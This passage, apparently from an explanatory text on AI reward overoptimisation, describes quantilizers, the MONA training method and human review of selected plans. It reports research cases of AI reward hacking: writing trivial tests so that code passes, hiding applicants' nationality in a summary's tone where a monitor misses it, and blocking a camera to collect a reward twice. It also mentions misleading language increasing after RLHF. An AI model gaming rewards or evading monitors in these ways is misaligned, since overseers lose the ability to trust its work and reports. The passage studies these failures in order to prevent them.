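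*Machine Bullshit* (2025) also found that approval and misleading language rose together after RLHF. The share of responses with a perfect rating rose by 48%, to more than 80%. In a test of political neutrality, vague "weasel words" increased by about 9.8% and unverified claims by 4.2%.

### Quantilizers

A quantilizer limits how much a search can exploit its predictor by choosing at random among good plans instead of taking the best one. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, trace the method to Taylor (2015) and list it among ways to avoid overoptimising a reward. It works as follows:

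1. Start with a source of ordinary plans, such as a model that imitates human planners.
2. Rank its plans by proxy score, and keep the top fraction q.
3. Choose one of these at random, in proportion to how often the source produces it.

If the source produces a plan with probability b, the quantilizer produces it with probability b/q if the plan is in the top fraction and 0 otherwise. No plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. Multiplying each plan's probability by the harm it would do, and adding up the results, gives

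expected harm ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of the source's plans

This holds whatever errors the predictor makes, as long as no plan has negative harm that could offset the rest.

In the example with flawed schemes, a q of 0.01 gives a 1% chance of choosing a flawed one and an average gain of 1.82. That is slightly better than picking the best of 100 schemes and far better than picking the best of 10,000. With a q of 0.001, the chance rises to 10% and the gain falls to 1.66. With a q of 0.0001, the quantilizer always chooses a flawed scheme. Engineers who don't know how common the flaws are can't calculate the best q, but they can decide how much extra risk to allow.

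The bound gives little protection if human planners' own schemes are often harmful. It can also grow quickly over a series of decisions. Quantilizing ten successive steps at a q of 0.1 can make a particular sequence ten billion times as likely as it would be if the source chose every step. And the method gives up nearly all plans that the source would almost never produce, including excellent ones. A city that wanted a completely new kind of transit network would have to choose a very small q, and the bound allows a lot of harm when q is that small.

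### MONA

MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", changes how training rewards a series of actions. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards each action for everything that follows from it. Suppose an AI transit planner writes a survey of residents and then uses the results to argue for a scheme. If training rewards it for winning the vote, it can learn to write leading questions, even if nobody notices their purpose.

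Under MONA, training rewards each action only for its immediate result and for an overseer's opinion of how useful it will be later:

reward = immediate reward + overseer's approval

The overseer judges the survey before anyone knows how the vote went, so the planner gets no extra reward when leading questions help win the vote. It learns to ask them only if a survey that includes them looks good to the overseer. It can still learn to prepare for later steps, but only in ways the overseer thinks are worthwhile.

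Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three experiments:

- **Writing tests and programs.** A language model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself, which earned reward for passing them. Ordinary training led it to write correct but trivial tests, so its measured reward was high while its programs did badly on better tests. The MONA model had a lower measured reward but wrote better programs.
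- **Loan applications.** A model had to summarise each application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary. The researchers had made nationality a perfect guide to the rewarded decision. Ordinary training taught the model to convey it through the summary's tone, which a monitor didn't detect. With MONA, changing an applicant's nationality didn't affect the model's performance.
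- **A simulated grid.** An agent earned a reward for pushing one box into a hole while a camera watched. An agent that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with a box and collected the reward twice. The MONA agent didn't.

The overseer's foresight could be imperfect, but it had to be independent of the outcome for this to work. When approval in the loan task depended on the decisions that a fixed copy of the model went on to make, nationality reappeared in the summaries.

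MONA also limits performance, because a system can't learn a brilliant strategy if its early steps look pointless to the overseer. The researchers' example is a move by the Go program AlphaGo in 2016 that experts at first took for a mistake. The researchers said in 2025 that current systems probably didn't need MONA.

A more basic limit for planners is that MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. A transit planner that submits a complete scheme for one vote takes only one step. The overseer's approval of that scheme is also a proxy, and the planner could earn it with a misleading report. Engineers could divide the work into smaller steps that an overseer can judge accurately, but someone would then have to judge each one.

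### Fresh human checks on selected plans

People can also review the plans the search has chosen. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends testing a finished system against human judgements held back from training, because a high reward-model score isn't enough. People have to judge the selected plans, since a random sample of candidates would contain almost none of the rare flawed plans that a search ranks highest.

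They also need more time or information than the people whose ratings trained the predictor. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who spot-check a few outputs can be misled just as the study's evaluators were. The correct answers in their question task came from three to five people working without a time limit. That is too expensive for every output but might be affordable for one transit scheme. An automatic detector may not be a good substitute, because one that recognised a deliberately sabotaged model's faulty programs almost perfectly did little better than chance on those from Wen and colleagues' model.

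How well review works also depends on what the planner does after a refusal. Suppose reviewers catch nine flawed schemes in ten. After a search of 1,000 schemes, the winner has a 9.5% chance of being flawed, so the chance that it is flawed and passes review is only about 1%. After a search of a million, roughly the top hundred schemes are all flawed. If the planner submits the next scheme on its list after every refusal, a flawed one will pass after about ten reviews on average. The reviewers could instead end the search after two or three refusals and have the engineers repair the predictor, although they would sometimes do so because they had wrongly refused a good plan.
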